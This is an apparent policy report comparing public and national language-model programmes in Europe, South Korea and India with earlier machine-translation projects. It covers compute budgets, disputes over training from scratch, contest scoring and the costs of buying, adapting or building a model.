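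OpenEuroLLM's budget is about €37 million over three years, and the EU pays a little over half. Supercomputer time is granted separately, and the project had to wait for most of it. In December 2025, the project announced that EuroHPC had granted it more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). That is more than the main Apertus run used, though some of the hours are on older and slower chips. Three months later, Hajič still described finding enough computing for the final models as a significant challenge.

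During the first year, the OpenEuroLLM partners mostly prepared for larger models. They trained many 2-billion-parameter models to find out how much text to use in each language, and they put a shared catalogue of training data on several supercomputers. They also helped produce a collection of permissively licensed text, which they say matches or beats well-known collections whose legal status is less certain. In March 2026, the project was aiming to release an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

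The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 2 December 2026. If "next summer" meant the summer of 2026, it was a few months late. The release includes the weights, the code, the training logs and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The data for the final phase of training was still missing, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The partners trained the model on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

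OpenEuroLLM's Prelude model has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it would be of little use to an ordinary user. About 80% of its training text is English, computer code or mathematics, although *Prelude 9B* describes a "datamix with a European soul". The other 35 languages share roughly 2 trillion tokens. Apertus had about 6 trillion tokens in languages other than English, although these included Russian and many languages from outside Europe, such as Chinese.

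### How much computing the leaders use

Developers of the newest frontier models rarely publish their training compute, so the comparison has to use a slightly older one. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and came out in July 2024. Dividing this by the figure for Apertus gives

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6.74 × 10²⁴) ≈ 5.6

Of the three European models, the one trained with the most computing therefore used less than a fifth as much as a model that Meta had released for free 14 months earlier. In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) use 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a large model. GPT-4 crossed it in March 2023, and by June 2025 there were 33 such models. Only two were European, both from Mistral. Apertus would have needed about 50% more computing to reach the threshold.

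The gap looks even wider when measured by size. CNAS notes that most models governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. This comparison exaggerates the difference in cost, because very large models usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Computing power does not explain all of the gap in ability. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with its 36 trillion training tokens, the six-operations rule gives

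6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost the same as for Apertus. Yet in the Swiss team's own tests, Qwen3 scored 83.7% on the MMLU exam questions and Apertus 69.6%.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest two reasons for their model's weaknesses. First, they had not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. This mostly improves mathematics and coding. Second, they suspect that the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was too low for the larger model. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter version by less than usual, and the schedule left no time to find the best setting. The team could fix both problems without a bigger computer. The deleted websites probably mattered less, since they held only a small share of the text.

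A small model trained from scratch can score only slightly better than guessing. In the same tests, Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model from Sapienza University of Rome, got 30.7% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%.

### What openness makes possible

The strongest argument for these projects is that outsiders can examine how the models learned. With an ordinary open-weight model, researchers can rarely tell whether an odd answer appeared in the training text. The Apertus team has published its training code, saved checkpoints and the scripts for rebuilding its data. Researchers can therefore search the data for a passage and use the checkpoints to see when the model learned it.

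Openness also helps other developers, who can learn from a project's failures and reuse its data. The Swiss team behind Apertus tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but the model's errors suddenly rose after about 300 billion tokens and the team had to reverse the change. It also reported faults in the chips' driver software and in the operating system. A company would normally keep such lessons to itself. The team saved work by using a collection of instructions and answers that the EuroLLM developers had published.

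None of the three is perfectly open. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), an independent survey, found that EuroLLM-22B had a proper open-source licence but no datasheet, which is a standardised description of a model's training data. Anyone can also get most of these benefits without European funding, because the American OLMo models are fully open and score higher in English than Apertus or EuroLLM.

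Models trained from scratch can still depend on foreign technology. All three projects trained on Nvidia chips. The EuroLLM developers used Alibaba's Qwen models to write about 1.7 million mathematics examples, and Prelude's design closely follows Qwen3's. The Swiss team used Qwen3 to decide which answers followed its charter, a set of 11 principles to guide its model's answers on controversial subjects. In a small survey, about 97% of the Swiss residents who expressed an opinion agreed with the principles, though many of the principles, such as giving accurate answers, are hard to oppose.

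Relying on other models also weakens the claim to clean data. Alibaba, Google and Meta do not publish what they trained their models on, so text those models generate may derive partly from books or websites whose owners would have objected. This affects Apertus too, because the EuroLLM instructions it used were partly generated by such models.

### Small languages and confidential documents

Public developers can include languages that companies have little reason to serve. Apertus's results in Romansh and EuroLLM's translation scores support this argument. But Gemma translated the EU's official languages as well as EuroLLM did, and the best American closed models now handle even Maltese well. The argument is therefore strongest for languages like Romansh that have no large market and are not official in the EU, and for users who cannot send their text to an American company.

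One such user is the Swiss Canton of Ticino, which CNAS reports fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better translations than Meta's Llama Scout produces. Before any fine-tuning, Scout had been stronger than Apertus in the Swiss team's tests of general knowledge. For a narrow task, training on the right material can matter more than general ability, much as a small dictionary was enough for Canada's weather bulletins.

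Still, this is one customer, and CNAS gives no figures for quality or use. A fair comparison would have required fine-tuning Scout on the canton's material too. Running Scout, Gemma or Qwen on the canton's own computers would have kept the documents just as private. But Apertus offers the canton a domestic supplier and a record of the training data, which may matter to a public authority.

There is little other evidence of regular use. The public can try Apertus through a website called Public AI. The European Commission's translation department has also released a language model, and Slator reports that the Commission's document summarising service, eSummary, already uses it. Like eTranslation, that model had an intended user before it was released. Spain is taking a similar approach with ALIA, a set of models and data in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The government chose two uses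 in advance, a chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help diagnose heart failure, though both were still plans when Euronews described them in December 2025.

Tarkowski and Sieker support public models but think governments should judge them by whether they meet "documented public needs", rather than by how they rank in a race with the United States and China. This standard is sensible and does not require a frontier model, but someone has to document the needs and then count the users, which none of the three projects has done in its main reports.

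### Several models for the same 24 languages

Europe has funded several projects to build models that cover all 24 official EU languages. The OpenGPT-X project released one, Teuken-7B, before OpenEuroLLM started (The Decoder's *EU project releases 7B model that speaks 24 European languages* describes it). EuroLLM covers the same languages, and OpenEuroLLM intends its final models to do so. In the summer of 2026, the Commission chose another consortium, EUROPA, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters for these languages. Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* names the Italian company Domyn as the consortium's leader. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had reached that size in 2024, so the parameter target alone does not put EUROPA at the frontier.

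National projects add to the overlap. Poland, Portugal and the Netherlands are each developing a model for their own language. Germany's SOOFI has a somewhat different purpose, since the government wants a model that manufacturers can adapt for uses such as controlling robots. Its developers are aiming for 100 billion parameters and plan to train it in a Deutsche Telekom data centre instead of on a public supercomputer.

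Some of the duplication is less wasteful than it looks. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM worked together on synthetic training text for languages that have too little real text. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center develops ALIA, is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, and provided the computer used to train EuroLLM-22B, so its staff can apply what they learn on one project to the others.

The training runs of Apertus 70B, EuroLLM-22B and Prelude add up to about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so combining the projects would not have closed the gap in compute either. A merger might have saved more in skilled people, who are harder to count. If the same engineers had worked on one model after another, they might have caught a badly chosen learning rate sooner.

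### Whether large consortia are slower

EuroLLM, which had the smallest team, released its first two models within three months of each other in 2024. OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 partners, took 22 months to release a base model about the same size as EuroLLM's second. This difference could suggest that large consortia are slow, as could the experience of Eurotra, in which each country wrote the grammar for its own language.

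The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich launched the initiative behind Apertus in December 2023 and released the model 21 months later, taking almost as long as OpenEuroLLM. Their team was also large, with about 100 people named in the technical report. But Apertus was far bigger than OpenEuroLLM's model and could already follow instructions. One possible reason is that the computing centre was part of the project and could reserve part of its machine for the training. Its engineers worked with the researchers to fix faults as they appeared.

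OpenEuroLLM had to write software that worked on several different supercomputers, and it received its main computing grant ten months after it started. These computing problems may have delayed the project more than the number of partners did. But the two could be connected, because a consortium spread over many countries is less likely to have one computer that everyone can use.

The starting dates are also hard to compare. The EuroLLM researchers had worked together on translation before their first paper, and one of their computing grants came from a 2023 call for proposals, so counting only the months between announcements makes them look faster than they were. OpenEuroLLM had promised shared data and tests as well as models, and spent much of its first year on the data and tests.

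The three projects differ in size, funding, computers and goals, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. The pattern is equally consistent with small teams delivering sooner and with early access to one large computer mattering most. OpenEuroLLM's next model will be a slightly better test, because the partners now have their software, their data and most of their computing time.

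## National model programs in South Korea and India

South Korea made its model-building teams compete, whereas Europe has funded several teams side by side and let each finish. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a tournament to develop a national language model trained from scratch. The state provided processors and data, and planned an elimination about every six months. The goal was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

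That target is imprecise because the percentage depends on which tests a team takes and which foreign model it compares itself with. In the first round, each team chose its own foreign model as a target, so officials could report in January 2026 that some teams had reached 100% of their targets while conceding that Korea still trailed the best models.

### Entry, state support and the first scorecard

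Fifteen consortia applied. The ministry cut them to ten after reading their applications and to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The winners, announced on 4 August 2025, were led by the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the mobile operator SK Telecom, LG's research laboratory, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which grew out of a games company.

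The most valuable support was computing. The ministry supplied about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. An official quoted by 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답* put the rental cost at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team for six months, which suggests that the chip counts are per team. Upstage reports in *Solar Open2 250B* that training its second model took 2 million B200 chip-hours, or about three and a half months on 768 chips.

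The first evaluation, in January 2026, had a maximum of 100 points. DigitalToday gives the breakdown:

- Benchmarks counted for 40 points. A government agency's own tests made up 10 of these, 13 international tests made up 20, and five tests against the team's chosen foreign model made up the last 10.
- Ten outside specialists, who read the teams' technical reports and training logs, awarded up to 35 points.
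- Forty-nine professional users, including heads of AI start-ups, awarded up to 25 points after trying websites built on the models.

LG came first with 90.2 points, including all 25 available from users, and the average score was 79.7. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low. Naver had enough points to continue, but the ministry disqualified it for using parts of a Chinese model.

### What counts as trained from scratch

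The ministry's rules required Korean developers to do everything "from model design to pre-training" and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of breaking these rules. Ko claimed that Upstage had derived its 102-billion-parameter model, Solar Open, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

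Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale values inside the network. In some places their cosine similarity was 96.8%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. This measure shows how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, and |b| is the same for b. Cosine similarity can mislead because LayerNorm parameters commonly start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in much the same direction. For example, the invented lists (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 2.99 ÷ 3.02, or about 0.99, although they rise and fall in different places. Subtracting the average from each list first turns the measure into a correlation,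 which is −0.5 for these lists.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, made a similar objection the next day at a public briefing, where the company showed its training logs and saved checkpoints. Kim added that Solar Open's tokenizer shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries with the Chinese one (DigitalToday). Kim also argued that because LayerNorm parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. This argument was poor because Ko's comparison had not covered the other parameters. The logs were much better evidence, because a model that starts from random values makes far more errors early in training than one that starts from another model's weights. Ko apologised after the briefing (DigitalToday).

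The accusation against Naver was largely correct. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, reads images through a vision encoder, a separate network that converts pictures into numbers the language model can use. Critics found that the encoder's weights closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen on two measures, correlation and cosine similarity. Naver acknowledged that it had adapted Qwen's encoder, but called this a strategic choice and said the part of the model that handles language and reasoning was entirely its own (Newsspace (2026)). A company representative compared the encoder to a tool that Naver could later replace (The Asia Business Daily, *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

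On 15 January the ministry ruled that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them themselves. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had used existing encoder weights "as-is" and frozen, meaning training had left them unchanged (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026)). Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes the vision encoder as "unfrozen throughout training". Ryu may have had another document in mind, since he was talking about video and audio encoders and the report covers a model without audio. Naver would have broken the rule even with an unfrozen encoder, because training Qwen's weights further does not reset them.

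The rule may not have been clear in advance. Ryu said that Naver had never asked about encoders, but also promised more specific standards for the next round, with points based on how much of the training a team had done itself. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. In June it presented its own vision encoder. The ministry cleared Upstage and SK Telecom. It treated their failure to credit other people's work properly as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical one.

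The ministry's test covers only one kind of dependence. Naver had also used a small Qwen model to help grade its Korean training text, but this added no Chinese weights to the finished model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a method that can distinguish fine-tuned copies from independently trained models, but the method groups distilled models with the independent ones. The paper also cautions that the method's score does not prove a model's origin and recommends that investigators check release records too. Comparing weights can expose a copied component, but it cannot measure how much a national model depends on foreign ones.

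### How the benchmark leader lost

Because the program had lost two teams instead of one, the ministry held another selection round and in February added Motif Technologies, a start-up that had not been selected the first time. Five of the eight judges in this round had also judged earlier stages, according to 최 (2026) in *2026 국감: 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*.

The second evaluation, in August, kept the 40, 35 and 25 point split but changed the tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private testing company compiles from several benchmarks, now counted for 25 points and the government agency's tests for 15. Members of the public joined the professional users and awarded 10 of the 25 user points. The index scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), and the points from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and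 서, 2026).

| Team and model | Index score | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated only Motif 3, although it ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Ryu explained that it had done less well on usability and practical application (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif filed an objection and asked for the full scores, which the ministry then published with the other teams' consent.

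Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation. The published figures fit a simple conversion in which each index point was worth a quarter of an evaluation point, so a score of 100 would earn the full 25. If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have had about 78.9 points in total and LG about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. The choice of scale was therefore enough to decide which team stayed, although the result was procedurally fair because the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand.

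The user scores were just as decisive. If Motif had matched LG's 18.9, it would have tied with SK Telecom for first place. The users knew which company had made each model. The ministry had decided against blind tests because a user can often identify a model from its answers. Motif is far less famous in Korea than its rivals, which may have lowered its score, though its model may also have been harder to use.

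A dispute also arose about training to the test. An American data company, AfterQuery, had approached the teams around July, offering to raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, but it sees only a model's answers, not its training data. DARPA had reduced this problem in its shared speech recognition tests by keeping the test recordings secret. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted the ministry to limit the index's weight, warning that it could otherwise end up spending public money to climb a foreign leaderboard (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

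Ryu said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. The tests had also changed, so the total scores cannot be used to confirm this. For the same reason, LG's fall from 90.2 points to 69.0 does not mean that its model got worse.

### A third round and a larger prize elsewhere

The ministry originally planned to choose two finalists by the end of 2026 and support them through 2027. In October it expected to choose them in February 2027, although Edaily's *독자 AI파운데이션 모델 3차, 탈락 없을 수도…3개 모두 지원 검토* (2026) had reported that the ministry was considering keeping all three teams.

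The ministry may also try blind testing after all. On 20 November the Telecommunications Technology Association, which helps run the evaluation, sought bids to supply 12 days of computing for a blind preliminary test. *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026) reports that the supplier must keep the test questions and model weights off the public internet and cannot be one of the teams or their affiliates. The ministry had not yet confirmed how it would use the results.

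By then the government had a more ambitious AI project, a separate program to build a frontier model, which is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. Companies have to match the government's money (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants the older competition to continue with models for industry and public services. But Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds (quoted by Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

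The Korean teams entered a contest to build the country's most capable model, and more than a year later the government was planning a better-funded contest with the same purpose. The change may be sensible, since the leading models had improved quickly. But a contest motivates its entrants only if they know what they can win, and the finalists do not yet know how much their place will be worth.

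### India's subsidised processors

India chose more developers than South Korea and did not plan to eliminate them in rounds. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years, close to half of it for computing. Private data-centre operators supply the processors, and the government pays part of the bill. By late 2025 the mission offered more than 38,000 processors at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. Start-ups and researchers can apply to use them even if they are not building a national model.

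In January 2025 the mission also invited proposals for Indian foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt. In April it selected Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, and gave the company access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. It made more selections in batches, for a total of twelve by the autumn. The largest award, almost ₹989 crore, went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

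Sarvam's first release after its selection, Sarvam-M in May 2025, was a disappointment. It was a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small, a French open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Sarvam reported average gains of about 20% over the base model on tests in Indian languages. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called it embarrassing that people had downloaded the model only 23 times in two days. Two days of downloads are a poor measure of a model's quality, but the criticism spread because many Indians had expected a model of their own from the country's first national developer. Sarvam had not presented Sarvam-M as the model the mission was paying for.

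That model was presented at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam showed two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and released the weights of both in March. BharatGen presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model meant to cover the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

Sarvam said that its larger model beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with more than six times as many parameters, on most benchmarks. Sarvam ran these tests itself, and R1 was already a year old. Upstage had made a similar claim in January, when it reported that Solar Open's score in Korean was 110% of a later R1 version's (The Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*). R1 was a useful reference point for a small developer, but by 2026 a model could beat it without being near the frontier.

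### Judges, owners and customers

Both governments picked developers by reviewing proposals. Korea then committed itself to eliminating teams in rounds, which gave it a reason to collect comparable results every few months. India's approach avoided disputes over scoring and let developers work on different languages and uses, but the government had no regular opportunity to move processors from a weak team to a strong one. Korea's first two rounds also show that elimination may depend little on ability. One team lost its place because of an encoder, and another would have survived if the same test scores had been converted differently.

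Developers in both countries still commonly report their own scores. Upstage reports in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its score on a test of Korean office work rose from 3.4 to 86.8 in one generation, matching a much larger DeepSeek model. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 improved on its predecessor by an average of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). Korea's advantage is that anyone can compare these claims with outside scores, such as those on the Artificial Analysis index, where the two Korean models scored 37 and 35.

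The companies keep control of what they build with public help. Korea's ministry expects teams to share their results as open source, but Upstage released Solar Open 2 under its own licence. Sarvam used Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify a model and sell products based on it. In Korea's frontier program, by contrast, the state is to invest in exchange for shares, so it could benefit financially if the model sells.

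There is little evidence of paying customers. In June 2026 Upstage said that more than 200 companies were adopting its AI, and that new contracts in the first half of the year were worth more than those in all of 2025 (DigitalToday (2026)). That is the best commercial figure from either country, but it comes from the company and predates the release of Solar Open 2. SK Telecom cites services with 20 million users as a foundation for its model (SK Telecom (2025)), but that figure is a potential audience, not a count of people who chose A.X. India's national identity authority agreed in March 2025 to use Sarvam's technology for voice services, almost a year before Sarvam had a large model of its own. The agreement is therefore better evidence of demand for speech tools in Indian languages than for a model trained from scratch.

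## Which explanations of success and failure fit the cases

South Korea and India released their models too recently to show much about what makes a program succeed, so most of the evidence comes from older programs. The table shows how well eleven efforts did on their original goal, use, legacy and value for money. It leaves out Soviet machine translation, whose costs and use are hard to establish, and India's mission, whose main models are less than a year old.

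| Program | Met its goal? | Regular use | Legacy | Value for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American machine translation, 1954–66 | No | Limited | Experience that Toma took into Systran | Poor; human translators cost less |
| Systran at the Air Force and European Commission | Partly; good for skimming | Yes | A commercial system that lasted decades | Good for readers with no other translation |
| Météo (weather) | Yes | Daily from 1977 | A version for the 1996 Olympics | Good; little revision |
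| TAUM-Aviation (manuals) | No | None | None identified | Poor; translators still had to revise |
| DARPA speech tests | Yes | By researchers, for decades | Shared data and a testing method | Probably good |
| Fifth Generation | Partly; fast machines, no conversation | None | Trained researchers | Doubtful |
| Eurotra | No | None before PaTrans | Trained researchers, PaTrans | Poor |
| Europarl, Moses and eTranslation | Yes | 890 million pages in 2025 | Widely used data and software | Good |
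| SEA-LION | Largely | Named customers, no figures | Tests and data that outlast each base model | Cheap, but commercial models may do as well |
| Apertus | Partly; open, but well behind rivals | One known public customer | Too early | Unclear |
| South Korea's contest | Not yet | Company figures only | Too early | Unclear |

### Users, targets and techniques

Programs tended to succeed when they had an identified user, an explanation that fits more of these cases than any other. Canada's weather service, the Air Force's engineers and the Danish company that paid for PaTrans all had a steady supply of text and a reason to translate it. The Fifth Generation project and Eurotra had no such user.

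The aircraft manual system had the same team and customer as Météo, but it failed because the manuals were too hard for the team's methods. Boitet (1995), in *Factors for success (and failure) in Machine Translation*, separates translation for "watchers", who follow foreign material, from translation for people who revise the output. Watchers tolerate errors that would make revising slower than translating from scratch. A version of the Georgetown system stayed in use at a European research centre until 1975, nine years after ALPAC's verdict, because scientists there wanted to read Russian papers and didn't need polished translations. A system therefore needs users who can tolerate the errors its method makes.

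A good target helps researchers improve a technique, but it doesn't create demand for the result. Shared, measurable targets helped speech recognition a great deal because DARPA's teams could see whose method had worked and copy it. Japan's researchers also met a speed target, but hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines they built. No rival team was working towards the same target, and no customer had asked for it. Météo succeeded without a shared test.

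Early commitment to one technique does not by itself explain failure. The Fifth Generation project committed to logic programming, and Eurotra kept to hand-written grammars while IBM was building systems that learned from text. But Systran also kept to hand-written rules for decades, and it found far more readers than either. The Japanese project suffered because it was hard to change techniques once it had built special processors. The European Commission, by contrast, moved from Systran's rules to Moses's statistics and then to a neural network, and kept its archive of translations throughout.

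### Countries, data and steady money

Eurotra is the only case that strongly supports blaming failure on the division of work by nationality. Its Danish module was useless unless it fitted the modules from every other country. Three grants to groups from several countries paid for Moses, which worked well because contributors had less to agree on when adding features to a program that already ran. The Fifth Generation project found no customers even though it was almost entirely Japanese.

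Reusable data and tools have a better record. Europarl, Moses and the recordings that DARPA paid for all helped people who had no connection to the sponsors. The best counterexample is again from Japan, where few outsiders could run the larger programs that the ministry gave away. Data and tools count as a legacy only if other people can use them on their own equipment.

Steady funding mattered to Systran and eTranslation, which improved through years of small corrections. But it was not enough for the Fifth Generation project, which had money for eleven years, or for Eurotra, which had it for about ten. Sponsors also tend to keep paying for what already works, so steady funding may be a result of success as much as a cause.

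Having a suitable user is therefore the best explanation of why programs succeeded or failed, and having reusable data is the second best. Shared targets help under narrower conditions, and the other three explanations are weak by themselves.

### Why the ranking is uncertain

The eleven cases cannot cover all 64 combinations of six explanations that may each be true or false of a given program. Several causes also occur together. Eurotra lacked a user, divided its work by country and kept using hand-written rules, so its failure cannot show which of these mattered most. The two Canadian systems are the clearest comparison because they had the same team and customer, but they are only one pair.

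The verdicts also depend on who is judging. Boitet distinguishes success at the conceptual, engineering, operational, commercial and communicative levels, and notes that researchers, users, vendors and funders care about different ones. In June 1992 Wolfgang Bibel, who was judging the idea behind the Fifth Generation project, called it an outstanding success. A press report from the same month, kept by San José State University, judged the project as an industrial program and described it as "fizzling to a close" without the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

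Many of those who have judged these programs, supporters and sceptics alike, had a stake in the verdict. Pigott recalls that senior Commission officials praised or denigrated Systran according to "its political acceptability at the time". Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom led Apertus or SEA-LION, write in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that Apertus aimed to stay "within striking distance" of the best open models and did well across many languages. But in the Swiss team's own tests, Apertus scored well below a Llama model of the same size on English exam questions. Among the sceptics, Tanner and colleagues warn against stranded public investment. Several of them work at the Brookings Institution, and they disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to it, though they say donors did not influence the findings.

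There is also no record of what would have happened without each program. ALPAC could at least use the price of human translation as a benchmark, but there is no comparable price for a trained researcher or a change in a government's bargaining power.

### What differs now

In 1981 nobody knew how to build a computer that could hold a conversation, but a ministry can now download a model that does. The old warning about committing to a technique too early is therefore less relevant, and Lu and colleagues advise governments to copy published designs instead of inventing their own. The lesson from the weather bulletins, that good output requires a narrow subject, is also weaker now that one general model can translate both forecasts and aircraft manuals.

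Countries can also use foreign open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at about four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The larger gap may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions. By any of these measures, a national project that takes two years will compete with foreign models developed after it started.

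This makes it more important to have an identified user, because civil servants who dislike the national model can already use another one in their browser. It also strengthens the case for reusable data, which a team can apply to each new base model. But according to CNAS, only 5% of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026 were data projects, and only one government in five has a project with an explicit data component. Steady funding also matters more, since a model trained once soon becomes outdated, yet 40% of the countries in the index back only one project.

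Working at the frontier now costs far more than the older programs' budgets could cover. Eurotra spent roughly 60 million ECU and could claim to be among the world's leading translation projects. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. South Korea's government plans to put $3.5 billion into a frontier model, which would cover about a month of computing at Anthropic's rate, although Anthropic's figure includes serving its customers.

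In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that a coalition of countries would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. More than half would go on chips and data centres, about $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on keeping the support of voters and industries. Leicht admits that the computing figures may be far off, but they would have to be too high by a factor of a hundred for a mid-sized country to afford the effort.

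### Buying, adapting and building

Lu and colleagues describe a range of options. A government can pay a supplier for each request, or rent a private copy of a model inside an approved data centre. It can keep its files in its own database and have a purchased model answer questions from them, as a Singaporean training agency does with 30,000 customer cases a quarter. It can also fine-tune an open-weight model or train one from scratch. Lu and colleagues count fine-tuning as building because the government controls the result, but its costs are so different from those of training from scratch that it should be a separate category, called adapting.

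They ask governments to weigh sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available talent and power, fit with local language and law, and how quickly the technology is changing. They don't recommend one answer, and they note that neither Singapore nor Switzerland makes its agencies use the national model for everything.

The table shows some of their training figures. They give dollar costs only for Olmo and DeepSeek, and both work out to $2 per chip-hour. The other two costs are estimates based on the same rate.

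| Model | Route | Chip-hours | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, 70 billion parameters | Adapted from Llama | 76,160 | $0.15 million |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | From scratch | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | From scratch | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion | From scratch | 6 million | $12 million |

Training figures like these often cover only the final run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments raise the total to between 1.2 and 4 times that figure. A newer study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), found that final runs took 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, which implies totals of roughly four to ten times the final run. But companies also explore ideas they never release, so a public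 team that follows a proven design should need less.

### A worked example

Suppose a country of ten million people wants an assistant for 100,000 civil servants. Each makes 20 requests a day on 220 working days, and a request uses 2,000 tokens, counting question and answer:

100,000 × 20 × 220 × 2,000 = 8.8 × 10¹¹ tokens a year

We assume that a commercial supplier charges an average of $5 per million tokens, which comes to $4.4 million a year. If the government runs its own model instead, we assume it rents 128 chips around the clock at $2 per chip per hour, or $2.2 million a year. We also assume that staff cost $150,000 each per year and that the government needs 5 people to buy access to a model, 20 to adapt one and 60 to build one. Adapting means repeating SEA-LION's adaptation every year, while building means training a model like Apertus once. For training, we assume a total cost,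 including experiments, of four times the cost of the final run.

| Cost over three years ($ million) | Buy | Adapt | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Training and experiments | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| Staff | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 82 |

The prices and staff numbers are invented, so the small difference between buying and adapting means little. Adapting becomes cheaper than buying once the supplier charges more than about $5.80 per million tokens, and building does so at about $30. Building costs $48 million with the lowest multiplier for experiments (1.2) and $154 million with the highest (10), so it remains the most expensive choice across that range.

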